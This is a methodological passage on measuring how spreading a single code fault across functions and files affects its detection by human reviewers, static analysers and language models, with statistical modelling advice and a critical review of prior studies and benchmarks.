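Comparing levels one at a time ignores their order. A logistic regression uses all five together. If *p* is the chance of finding a fault, its *log-odds* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the model is

log-odds = *a* + *u* + *b* × level + *c* × units + *d* × level × units

where "units" is 1 for review in units and 0 for review of the whole codebase. The coefficient *b* is the effect of one more level for a reviewer with the whole codebase, and *d* (unrelated to the *d* in the sample-size formula) is the additional effect when reviewers work in units. The term *u* is a *random effect*, a separate adjustment for each family that makes all its versions easier or harder to find. The model assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve and estimates its width.

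Without *u*, the regression would treat ten results from one family as if they came from ten unrelated faults. *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in *psychophysics*, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, where each person answers many times. The older solution is to fit a curve to each person's answers and then compare the curves. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti found that a single model with random effects had more statistical power (*Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, 2012). Fitting separate curves would be even less practical here, because a family may have only five results for each kind of review.

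The fitted coefficients measure differences in log-odds. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a detection rate of 95 percent to 87 percent, but a rate of 50 percent to 27 percent. The gap in percentage points can therefore widen even if *d* is zero, so the experimenter should convert the fitted curves back to percentages before comparing them.

The conversion should average over the families. Suppose a typical family has an 80 percent chance of detection and the random effects have a standard deviation of 2. The average across all families is then about 71 percent, because the hard families fall further below 80 percent than the easy ones rise above it. A statistician discussing *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also favours averaging when estimating the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

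For the invented data, a separate logistic curve for each kind of review fits well without random effects. Each additional level multiplies the odds of detection by 0.75 in whole-codebase reviews and by 0.46 in reviews of separate units. From the fitted curves, the best estimate of where the gap reaches the 10-point margin is about level 2.6. A report should give both this estimate and the failure point, level 4, which is the first tested level with strong evidence that the gap has reached the margin.

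### Guesses and lapses

An ordinary logistic curve approaches 100 percent at one end and zero at the other. Real reviewers sometimes miss an obvious fault or get credit for a lucky guess. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, deal with the equivalent problem in psychophysics by adding two parameters:

detection = *γ* + (1 − *γ* − *λ*) × *F*(level)

In a dispersion experiment, the curve *F* falls from 1 to 0. The *guess rate* *γ* is the lowest possible detection rate, and the *lapse rate* *λ* is the share of faults that reviewers miss even when the faults are as easy as possible to find. If reviewers must name the mechanism to get credit, *γ* should be close to the rate at which they report the same mechanism in clean twins.

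Ignoring lapses can distort the whole curve. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer completed six blocks of about 50 trials each and made no mistakes in the easiest one. Adding one wrong answer to that block cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 when *λ* was fixed at zero. A mistake there was almost impossible under the original curve, so the fit could accommodate it only by becoming much shallower. With *λ* free to vary, the slope was 1.062, almost unchanged.

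Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating *λ* but keeping it between 0 and 0.06. That limit suits trained observers looking at simple stimuli. In the invented data, reviewers miss 10 percent of the faults even at level 1, so the same limit could distort the curve. Wichmann and Hill also found 120 trials too few for reliable estimates under some arrangements of stimulus levels, and each invented curve has only 150 results.

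Letting the lapse rate vary in the fit may not remove the bias either. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that ignoring lapses causes bias. But significant bias remained under Wichmann and Hill's remedy. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting such curves, the data contain almost no information about lapses unless some trials are very easy. An experimenter can supply that information with *catch trials*, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes as trials with a stimulus too strong to miss. In code review, a catch trial could be a wrong sign in a three-line function. If reviewers miss 4 percent of those, 4 percent is a reasonable starting value for *λ*.

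### How far a fitted threshold can move

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. METR evaluates AI models and estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a logistic curve to results on about 230 tasks. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours.

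As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so removing them made it steeper and it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

Other reasonable choices also moved the estimate:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
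|---|---|
| Removing a term that had wrongly flattened the curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other plausible curves | About a 1.5-fold range for Opus 4.6 |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 12 hours to about 7 for Opus 4.6 |
| Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths | Roughly 25 to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

Most of these results fall within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive because its horizon was near the end of the available range of task lengths, and there were no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the lower part of the curve.

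Results far from the threshold can also lower the estimate. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated 50 percent horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

The invented review data have the same weakness at one end. The logistic curve for review in units falls to 50 percent at level 4.0. Lowering the curve's maximum from 100 percent to 95, to allow for lapses, doesn't change that estimate, because there are data on both sides of it. The whole-codebase curve falls to 50 percent at level 8.6 with a maximum of 100 percent and at 7.9 with a maximum of 95. Neither figure means much, because the data stop at level 5. Both curves have data at every tested level, so it is safer to compare detection rates at those levels than to compare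 the levels at which the curves would reach 50 percent.

METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families and refitting the curve each time. A dispersion experiment can do the same with fault families, keeping all the results from each family together. METR also tested each type of curve on task families left out of the fitting, and a model with the same slope for every AI system predicted best. An experimenter with several reviewers might give them a common slope too, but the two kinds of review need separate slopes because the experiment measures the difference between them.

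Errors in measuring dispersion also affect the curve, much as errors in task length affect METR's. If a static call graph misses some links, the recorded distances will be wrong and the fitted curve will usually be flatter than the true one. The horizontal axis could instead show boundary crossings, which have less of this error because the experimenter sets the boundaries.

### When a breakpoint is justified

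The term "failure point" can suggest a level beyond which detection suddenly collapses. A *breakpoint model* describes such a change with two straight lines on the log-odds scale that meet at an estimated level. It has four parameters (a starting value, two slopes and the meeting point), so it can closely fit data from five levels even if there is no real break.

The breakpoint model is reasonable if the experimenter expected a sudden change for a reason known beforehand, such as a limit on how much text the reviewer can receive, and tested several levels on each side of it. It should also predict left-out families better than a smooth curve does. The usual significance test doesn't apply, because the smooth curve has no breakpoint to estimate. Instead, the experimenter can simulate many data sets from the smooth curve and count how often adding a breakpoint improves the fit at least as much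 as it did in the real data. Wichmann and Hill recommend simulation for checking fitted curves in general, since standard tests can be unreliable with small samples.

In the invented data, detection declines steadily, with no sign of a sudden drop. The smooth curve for review in units predicts 27.4, 24.8, 20.5, 14.9 and 9.3 detections, and the actual counts are 27, 25, 21, 15 and 9. Level 4 is the first level where the gap is large enough to establish with 30 families.

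### A gap that never opens

Suppose level 5 had produced the results of level 2, a gap of 3 points with an interval from −8 to 15. It would be accurate to report that the estimated gap was 3 points at four boundary crossings and that the data are evidence against a gap above 15. Reporting that division into units makes no difference would be wrong, because the data are compatible with a loss of 15 points. Song compares two reviewers whose scores did not differ significantly and states that the result does not establish equivalence.

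The experimenter can claim that any gap is below the margin only if the upper end of the interval is below 10 points. If the true gap is zero and the two kinds of review disagree on 10 percent of families, about 79 families give an 80 percent chance of meeting this condition.

The gap can't exceed the detection rate of the reviewers who see the whole codebase. If they find only 8 percent of the faults, the gap is at most 8 points, however much information the unit reviewers lack. The experimenter should therefore report both detection rates next to every gap. The experimenter can also test the procedure with a condition that ought to produce a gap. For example, at level 5 of the refund family, reviewers who see one file each and get no summaries can't establish the fault. If they still appear to match the whole-codebase reviewers, they may have had access to other files, or the graders may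 have given credit for warnings that apply equally to the clean twin.

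## What studies have found as faults spread

The detection curves in the previous section are invented, but researchers have studied parts of the same question. Some tested static analysers on larger and more complicated programs, some asked people to find defects that depend on distant code, and some tested how far language models can follow a chain of calls. Most of these studies used different faults at each level of spread, and several measured understanding or repair instead of detection.

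### Static analysers

In *Using a Diagnostic Corpus of C Programs to Evaluate Buffer Overflow Detection by Static Analysis Tools* (2005), Kratkiewicz and Lippmann tested five analysers on tiny programs with one buffer overflow each. The collection's *scope* attribute places similar overflows in one function, in two functions or in two files, so the results could show an effect of spread. The best analyser, PolySpace, missed only one overflow, so scope can have made almost no difference to it. ARCHER also did well and raised no false alarms, but Kratkiewicz and Lippmann named its analysis across functions as one of two areas that needed work.

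Walden, Messer and Kuhl objected in *Measuring the Effect of Code Complexity on Static Analysis Results* that such programs are too small to show the complexity of complete software. They also described an earlier study that cut small samples out of real programs because its tools could not analyse the full source code. Their own test used 35 complete open-source C or C++ programs, each with a known *format string* vulnerability. Functions such as `printf` take a format string, which is text with markers for where to insert values. If a program uses a stranger's text as the format string, the stranger can add markers that read or overwrite memory.

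Walden and colleagues ran one commercial tool, Fortify Source Code Analyzer 4.5, on the vulnerable version of each program and on a later version with the flaw fixed.

| Lines of code | Programs | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 5,000 to 25,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Over 100,000 | 4 | 0 |

The counts add up to 20, although the paper gives a total of 22, or 63 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline, because a tool that found 63 percent of vulnerabilities in programs of every size would miss all four in the largest programs only about 2 percent of the time. The tool raised two false alarms on the 35 repaired versions, so its successes in small programs did not come from flagging everything.

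The reasons for the misses complicate this result. Of the 13 misses that Walden and colleagues explain, four occurred because the program called a formatting function that was missing from the tool's rules. In the other nine, the program passed a message to a formatting function through a function of its own, much as `fetch_order` passes on a record in the longer versions of the refund fault. Fortify failed to track the data there because of a bug in how it counted the arguments of functions that accept a variable number of them.

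One extra step on the path therefore hid a vulnerability, but only because the tool mishandled one feature of C. Fixing that mistake could have recovered all nine vulnerabilities without moving any code. Walden and colleagues suggest that larger projects contain more of these intermediate functions, which would explain why detection fell with size even though size caused none of the misses. An experimenter who sees a sudden drop after one relay should check the reviewing tool for a similar defect before attributing the drop to path length.

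### Juliet without its flow variants

Juliet's numbered flow variants could separate these explanations. In *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi ran three widely used commercial analysers, identified only as A, B and C, on 21,265 of Juliet's C and C++ test cases and 7,516 of its Java test cases. In the table, *d′* is calculated from the two published rates.

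| Language | Tool | Flawed functions flagged | Correct functions flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | A | 25% | 35% | −0.29 |
| C/C++ | B | 32% | 12% | 0.71 |
| C/C++ | C | 59% | 7% | 1.70 |
| Java | A | 14% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Java | B | 26% | 19% | 0.23 |
| Java | C | 3% | 1% | 0.45 |

Most of the tools' detection rates were below 50 percent, but Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi are wrong to conclude from this that the tools were about as good as random guessing or worse. A tool that flagged functions at random would flag the same share of flawed and correct ones, whatever that share was. Tool C did far better than that, flagging 59 percent of the flawed C and C++ functions and only 7 percent of the correct ones.

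Only tool A's results for C and C++ are worse than chance by this standard, and the scoring may be partly responsible. A warning in a flawed function counted as a detection only if it named the right weakness or a closely related one, but any warning in a correct function counted as a false alarm. A tool that found real flaws but labeled them vaguely or wrongly would lose credit for them, while its false alarms would still count against it.

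The paper divides its results by type of weakness, not by flow variant or number of files, so it can't show whether the tools did worse on variant 54, which has five files, than on variant 51, which has two. The overall rates also depend heavily on two of the 22 types of weakness, heap-based buffer overflow and operating-system command injection, which account for 47 percent of the C and C++ cases.

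The results by type show that a compact fault can be hard to find. All three tools missed every instance of six types of C and C++ weakness that their documentation listed as covered. These include using the wrong operator, comparing two values where the programmer meant to assign one, and leaving out the default case in a `switch` statement. A reader can usually see such mistakes within a few lines. If a comparison used them as its compact faults, spreading a fault would seem to make it no harder to detect, or even easier.

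Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi also ran the tools on older versions of three real programs with 44 known vulnerabilities in total. Each of the 12 vulnerabilities in Gzip and Dovecot, both written in C, was in a single file. Of the 32 in Tomcat, a Java web server, 19 spanned several files, nine were in several places in one file, and four were in a single place.

| Tool | Found in Gzip and Dovecot | Found in Tomcat |
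|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 12 (8%) | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| B | 0 of 12 (0%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| C | 1 of 12 (8%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |

All three tools did better on Tomcat, the program with the widely spread vulnerabilities. This is very weak evidence that spread helps tools find vulnerabilities, because the programs differ in language, size and type of vulnerability. Tools also got credit for a suitable warning at any one of a vulnerability's locations, which favoured vulnerabilities with several locations.

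Some of the detections were also doubtful. Tools A and C found the same vulnerability in Gzip, and both still reported it after the developers had fixed it. In the fixed version of Tomcat, tool A repeated two of its warnings and tool C repeated one.

In *Evaluating Bug Finders*, Delaitre, Stivalet, Fong and Okun (2015) analysed reports from 14 tools in SATE V, the fifth round of a NIST programme in which participants run analysers on code that NIST supplies. They concluded that code complexity was a major hindrance and that some code constructs impeded the tools much more than others. Complexity is broader than dispersion, because a complicated loop can make a function harder to analyse without moving anything to another file.

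In the more recent VulnBench 2.0, Snyk Code did equally well on same-file and cross-file vulnerabilities, apart from cross-site scripting. This doesn't suggest that crossing a file boundary is a general obstacle for static analysis. The older tools' failures and Snyk Code's difficulty with data passing from server to browser suggest that the obstacles are particular steps that a tool can't follow. A long path is more likely to contain such a step, so an experimenter should record the type of each step as well as the number of steps.

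### Human reviewers and delocalised defects

Letovsky and Soloway watched programmers misread delocalised plans, but did not test whether distance makes a defect harder to find. In *Object-Oriented Inspection in the Face of Delocalisation* (2000), Dunsmore, Roper and Wood looked back at an inspection experiment to see what the hardest defects to detect had in common. Many were delocalised, meaning that the information needed to recognise them was spread through the software.

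They argue that object-oriented programming makes this problem worse, because a short method may depend on behaviour it inherits from another class and on objects whose methods are in several more files. Their proposals for better inspection include choosing which code to read together and giving inspectors some understanding of the code they don't read.

Looking only at the hard defects is a weak way to measure the effect of spread, because easy defects may be delocalised just as often. Finding that six of ten hard defects were delocalised would suggest an effect if only one in ten easy defects was, but not if six in ten were. The hard defects may also have been subtle for other reasons.

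Dunsmore, Roper and Wood later tested three ways for inspectors to read code in *The Development and Evaluation of Three Diverse Techniques for Object-Oriented Code Inspection* (2003). One group used a checklist, another followed use cases through the code, and a third wrote abstract descriptions of the methods as they read. The researchers had developed the techniques partly in response to delocalisation, but the checklist was the most effective overall. Writing descriptions is therefore not necessarily the best use of a reviewer's time, though they could help someone reviewing a different unit.

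In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli compared how 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed code changes containing seeded defects. Each participant reviewed one small and two larger changes to an open-source program. The researchers also measured each participant's working memory, the ability to keep several pieces of information in mind while using them.

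Participants with greater working memory capacity tended to find more of the delocalised defects. The association was moderate, and for other defects it was close to zero. This fits the explanation that a reviewer must remember one part of a delocalised defect while reading another. For the refund fault, a reviewer who reaches `order_total` must still remember that `parse_amount`, perhaps several files earlier, can return whole dollars. The link with memory is better evidence for this explanation than a simple difference in difficulty would be, because there is no particular reason to expect memory to matter for a defect that is merely subtle.

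The result is still a correlation. People with greater working memory may differ in other ways, such as experience. The delocalised defects were also different defects from the others, rather than the same ones spread more widely. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli also found that reviewers were more effective on small changes. They could not draw a reliable conclusion about the effect of the order in which reviewers saw the parts of a change.

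### Splitting a change before review

In *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (2019), Di Biase, Bruntink, van Deursen and Bacchelli tested whether splitting a large change helps reviewers. They ran a controlled experiment with 28 professional developers and graduate students. Some reviewed a large change that mixed several purposes, while others reviewed the same work as separate changes, each with one purpose.

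Splitting the change had no detectable effect on the number of defects found or on how well participants understood the reasons for the change. It reduced the number of wrongly reported issues, so developers would spend less time investigating false reports. Reviewers of the split changes also looked for more context elsewhere in the code.

The experiment detected no difference in the number of defects found, but with 28 participants, this is weak evidence that splitting is harmless. If each group had 14 people, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.1 standard deviations or larger. If the number of defects found typically varied by two from person to person, splitting could have lowered the average by one without the researchers noticing.

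The kind of split matters even more. Di Biase and colleagues split work by purpose, which kept related code together, whereas dividing the web shop by directory separates `parse_amount` from `order_total`. Their reviewers could also look beyond a single piece, which a unit reviewer cannot do, and their extra searches for context may have made up for some of what the split hid. *PRWeaver* (August 2026) reports that dividing a planted change into pieces altered detection by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

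### Call chains in LooGLE v2

For language models, the most direct test of chain length measures comprehension and involves no fault. *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of questions about very long texts, including the full source code of Python projects. In the call-graph questions, a model has to work out how many functions lie on the chain of calls between two named functions.

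He et al. made a separate set of these questions to test the effect of depth, with 100 at each of three levels. They count depth in functions, so a chain of depth 4 has three steps, one fewer than the refund fault's dependency path.

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 29% | 23% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 28% | 20% |

As chains got longer, GLM-4-9B's score hardly changed, and the other two models' scores fell by 8 and 10 percentage points, declines that could be due to chance with 100 questions per level. These results do not support He and colleagues' conclusion that performance consistently declines as chains get longer.

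All nine scores are also consistent with guessing. The example question in the paper has four options. If the others do too, a model that chose at random would score 25 percent on average, and between about 17 and 33 percent on most sets of 100 questions. If a model is already guessing on the shallow questions, its scores can't show whether it does worse on the deep ones.

Another of their tests strengthens this suspicion. They removed nearly all of the code, giving GLM-4-9B only the four passages of a text most similar to the question, about 2,000 tokens in total. Its average across all question types fell from 26 to 11 percent, but its score on the call-graph questions stayed at exactly 27.2 percent, as one would expect if the model had been guessing.

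Larger models did better on the main set of call-graph questions. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 42 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 41 percent. But the average input had more than 200,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 could accept only 64,000. He and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long, so DeepSeek-R1 typically saw less than a third of the code. It must have answered some questions from function names, other clues, or call chains that survived the cut. Newer models have since replaced every model in the study.

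The best evidence on scattered information in *LooGLE v2* comes from its questions about companies' annual reports. He and colleagues asked the same questions once with the full reports, where the relevant facts were scattered through a long text, and once with only the necessary figures and formulas, placed next to each other. The reasoning required was the same both times.

| Model | Full reports | Needed facts only |
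|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 57% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 66% |

The paper's figures show large gains in every model's average when models received only the needed facts, although its text wrongly reports a drop. Most of the errors therefore came from finding and collecting the facts rather than from calculating with them. Here too, DeepSeek-R1's short input limit probably explains some of the difference.

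An experimenter could adapt this design from financial reports to code. After a reviewer misses the refund fault in the whole shop's code, the experimenter could give a fresh session only the five functions on the fault's path. If the reviewer then finds the fault, the difficulty was gathering the functions. If it still misses the fault, it can't follow the reasoning even with all the relevant code in view.

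### Tracing execution across files

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested comprehension in Python projects, using records of the projects' test runs. In one task, a model received a test and a collection of source files and had to list, in order, the files that the test used. The researchers varied how many of the supplied files were relevant. They tested seven models on 169 such items from 14 projects.

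Models usually named files that belonged to the chain but missed many others that did. Even when every supplied file was relevant, DeepSeek-R1 named only 36 percent of the files on the chain, though 95 percent of the files it named were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall. It found 56 percent of the files on the chain, and 82 percent of the files it named were correct. Its list was exactly right in 21 percent of the tests.

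Wang and colleagues attribute the missing files to difficulty with links that take several steps. This is plausible, since a file that the test imports directly is easier to identify than one several calls away. But the condition with only relevant files is puzzling, because a model could have achieved nearly perfect precision by listing every file it received. If those files included the whole chain, it would have found that too.

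The models may have been too selective, or the prompt may have been incomplete. The paper states in one place that the collection contains every file on the chain and in another that it contains a subset, and the researchers limited the text to 20,000 tokens. If some files were left out, the low scores would reflect the selection of code as well as the models' ability to trace it. The researchers recorded how many times each test moved between files, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by that number, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with chain length.

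Their other task comes closer to measuring how much worse models do when they see only part of the relevant code. Models had to predict a value in a test, which usually required following data through several files. In one condition they received the files that the test had used, up to 10,000 tokens. In the other, a keyword search chose the files.

| Model | Files that the test used | Files chosen by search | Difference |
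|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 12.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 10.0 points |

All seven models scored worse with the search results, by 8.5 to 14.8 points. Tripling the search results to 30,000 tokens changed the scores by −2.6 to +4.3 points, so adding text did not reliably make up for missing the right text. For a reviewer who works in units, the equivalent step is choosing which other files to show with each unit.

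The two conditions differ in both missing and irrelevant code, so the loss can't be attributed to either one alone. The scores also partly reflect memorized public code. When Wang and colleagues changed the test inputs and updated the correct answers, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69.1 to 65.0 percent and GPT-4.1 Mini from 66.6 to 58.8. Like the changed tests, seeded faults have an advantage over historical ones, because their descriptions can't have been in any model's training data. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 Mini have also been superseded.

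### Longer compositions in CodeWalk

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CODEWALK*, tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They joined existing programming problems into larger ones and measured how success changed with *N*, the number of problems joined. The four kinds of task differ in how closely they resemble the spread of a fault:

- **Repair:** fix *N* separate bugs in one project, given the tests that fail.
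- **Proof:** add the annotations that a checking program needs to verify a chain of *N* functions.
- **Running time:** classify how the running time of a chain of *N* functions grows with its input.
- **Equivalence:** decide whether two chains of *N* Java methods always give the same results.

| Task | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 3 | *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | Not tested |
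| Proof | 94% | 69% | 35% | 0% |
| Running time | 68.8% | 65% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Equivalence | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |

The figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's performance also declined on every task, but it scored 58 percent on proofs with three functions, considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The repair task varies the number of faults rather than how widely a single fault is spread. Fang and colleagues chose bugs whose fixes share files, so the bugs in a group are close together. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed all 200 single bugs but only 78.6 percent of the groups of three. If the bugs were equally hard and it failed on each one independently, it should have fixed at least 95 percent of the groups. Something about handling several bugs at once made the task harder, which is another reason to put only one seeded fault in each copy of the code.

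Fang and colleagues attribute this to interference between the bugs. They count a failure as interference if the model fixed each bug alone but failed on the group, and they report that all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures meet this definition. That result adds no information, because a model that fixes every bug alone can only fail in this way. The failures could come from edits that disturb each other, or from the difficulty of sorting out several failing tests without a description of each bug.

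In the running-time task, each function depends on the one before it, because it takes that function's output as its input. If one function turns a list of *n* items into a list of *n*² items, a reader who overlooks this will misjudge every later function. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy roughly halved between one function and ten. That comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers discarded longer chains whose answer matched that of their slowest function alone, a filter that could not be applied to single functions. Chains of two and ten functions were both filtered, and accuracy fell from 65 to 35 percent between them.

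In the proof task, a longer chain also requires more writing, because each function needs its own annotations. The steep decline on this task therefore reflects the difficulty of writing a complete proof as well as following the path, whereas a reviewer only has to identify the faulty connection.

### A planted difference in a longer chain

The equivalence task is the most similar to detecting a seeded fault. Each item has two programs built from matching pairs of methods. In half of the items, the two methods in every pair behave identically although their code differs. In the other half, the researchers inserted at a random position one pair whose methods behave differently, then ran both programs to confirm that their final results differed.

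Overall accuracy fell to about 73 percent at *N* = 10 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Both models still detected the planted difference almost every time, but the share of equivalent programs they correctly accepted fell from more than 97 percent at *N* = 1 to about half at *N* = 10. In the terms of a review experiment, the hit rate stayed near its maximum while the false-alarm rate rose from under 3 percent to about 50 percent.

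If the hit rate stayed at 98 percent, a rise in false alarms from 2 to 50 percent would cut *d′* from 4.1 to 2.1. A detection curve based on hits alone would be flat and would not show this loss. In the experiment by Di Biase and colleagues, splitting a change also reduced false reports without a detectable effect on the defects found. In both cases, the amount of code under review seems to have affected false alarms more than hits.

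The planted difference was always in one pair of methods, so it did not become more spread out. The path from fault to effect did get longer. In a chain of ten methods, a difference planted at a random position had to pass through an average of 4.5 later methods to reach the final result. But a model could notice the difference without following that path, and every planted difference was known to affect the result. A model that rejected the programs as soon as it saw any real difference would therefore always have been right.

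The refund fault would be a harder test of the same kind, because even a reader who compares the faulty shop with the correct one and sees both edits has to work out how they combine.

### What each study varied

Newer studies of detection, such as Chen and colleagues' work on pull requests, compare faults that need more or less distant code, but they use different faults at each distance. The table includes earlier work on repair, added context and separate commits because each varied something that a dispersion experiment needs.

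| Study | What varied | What it measured | Same fault at several spreads? | Whole compared with pieces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratkiewicz and Lippmann | Scope and other attributes of an overflow | Detection by analysers | Yes | No |
| Walden and colleagues | Size of the program | Detection by an analyser | No | No |
| Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi | Tool and type of weakness | Detection by analysers | In the test cases, but not in the results | No |
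| Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) | Kind of defect, judged afterwards | Detection by people | No | No |
| Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli | Kind of defect, size and order of changes | Detection by people | No | No |
| Di Biase and colleagues | Mixed or separate changes | Detection by people | No | Yes, divided by purpose |
| He and colleagues | Depth of a call chain | Comprehension | No fault | No |
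| Wang and colleagues | Choice of supplied files | Comprehension | No fault | Partly |
| Fang and colleagues | Number of problems joined | Repair, proof, comprehension and comparison | No | No |
| Nashid and colleagues | Location of natural bugs | Repair | No | No |
| Lira and colleagues | Callers and called functions supplied | Detection by models, without safe functions | No | Partly |
| Majumdar | Single commits or full code | Detection by analysers | No | Yes, divided by time |
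| Tal and colleagues | Same-file or cross-file vulnerabilities | Detection by analysers and models | No | No |

None of these studies varied both how far a fault was spread and whether the code was examined whole or in pieces. Kratkiewicz and Lippmann varied the spread of similar faults but gave each tool the complete program. Di Biase et al. and Majumdar compared whole code with pieces but did not vary how far each fault was spread. A simple test of both could remove the labels from Juliet's variants 51 to 54, then have one group of reviewers read all the files of each case together and another group read them one at a time.
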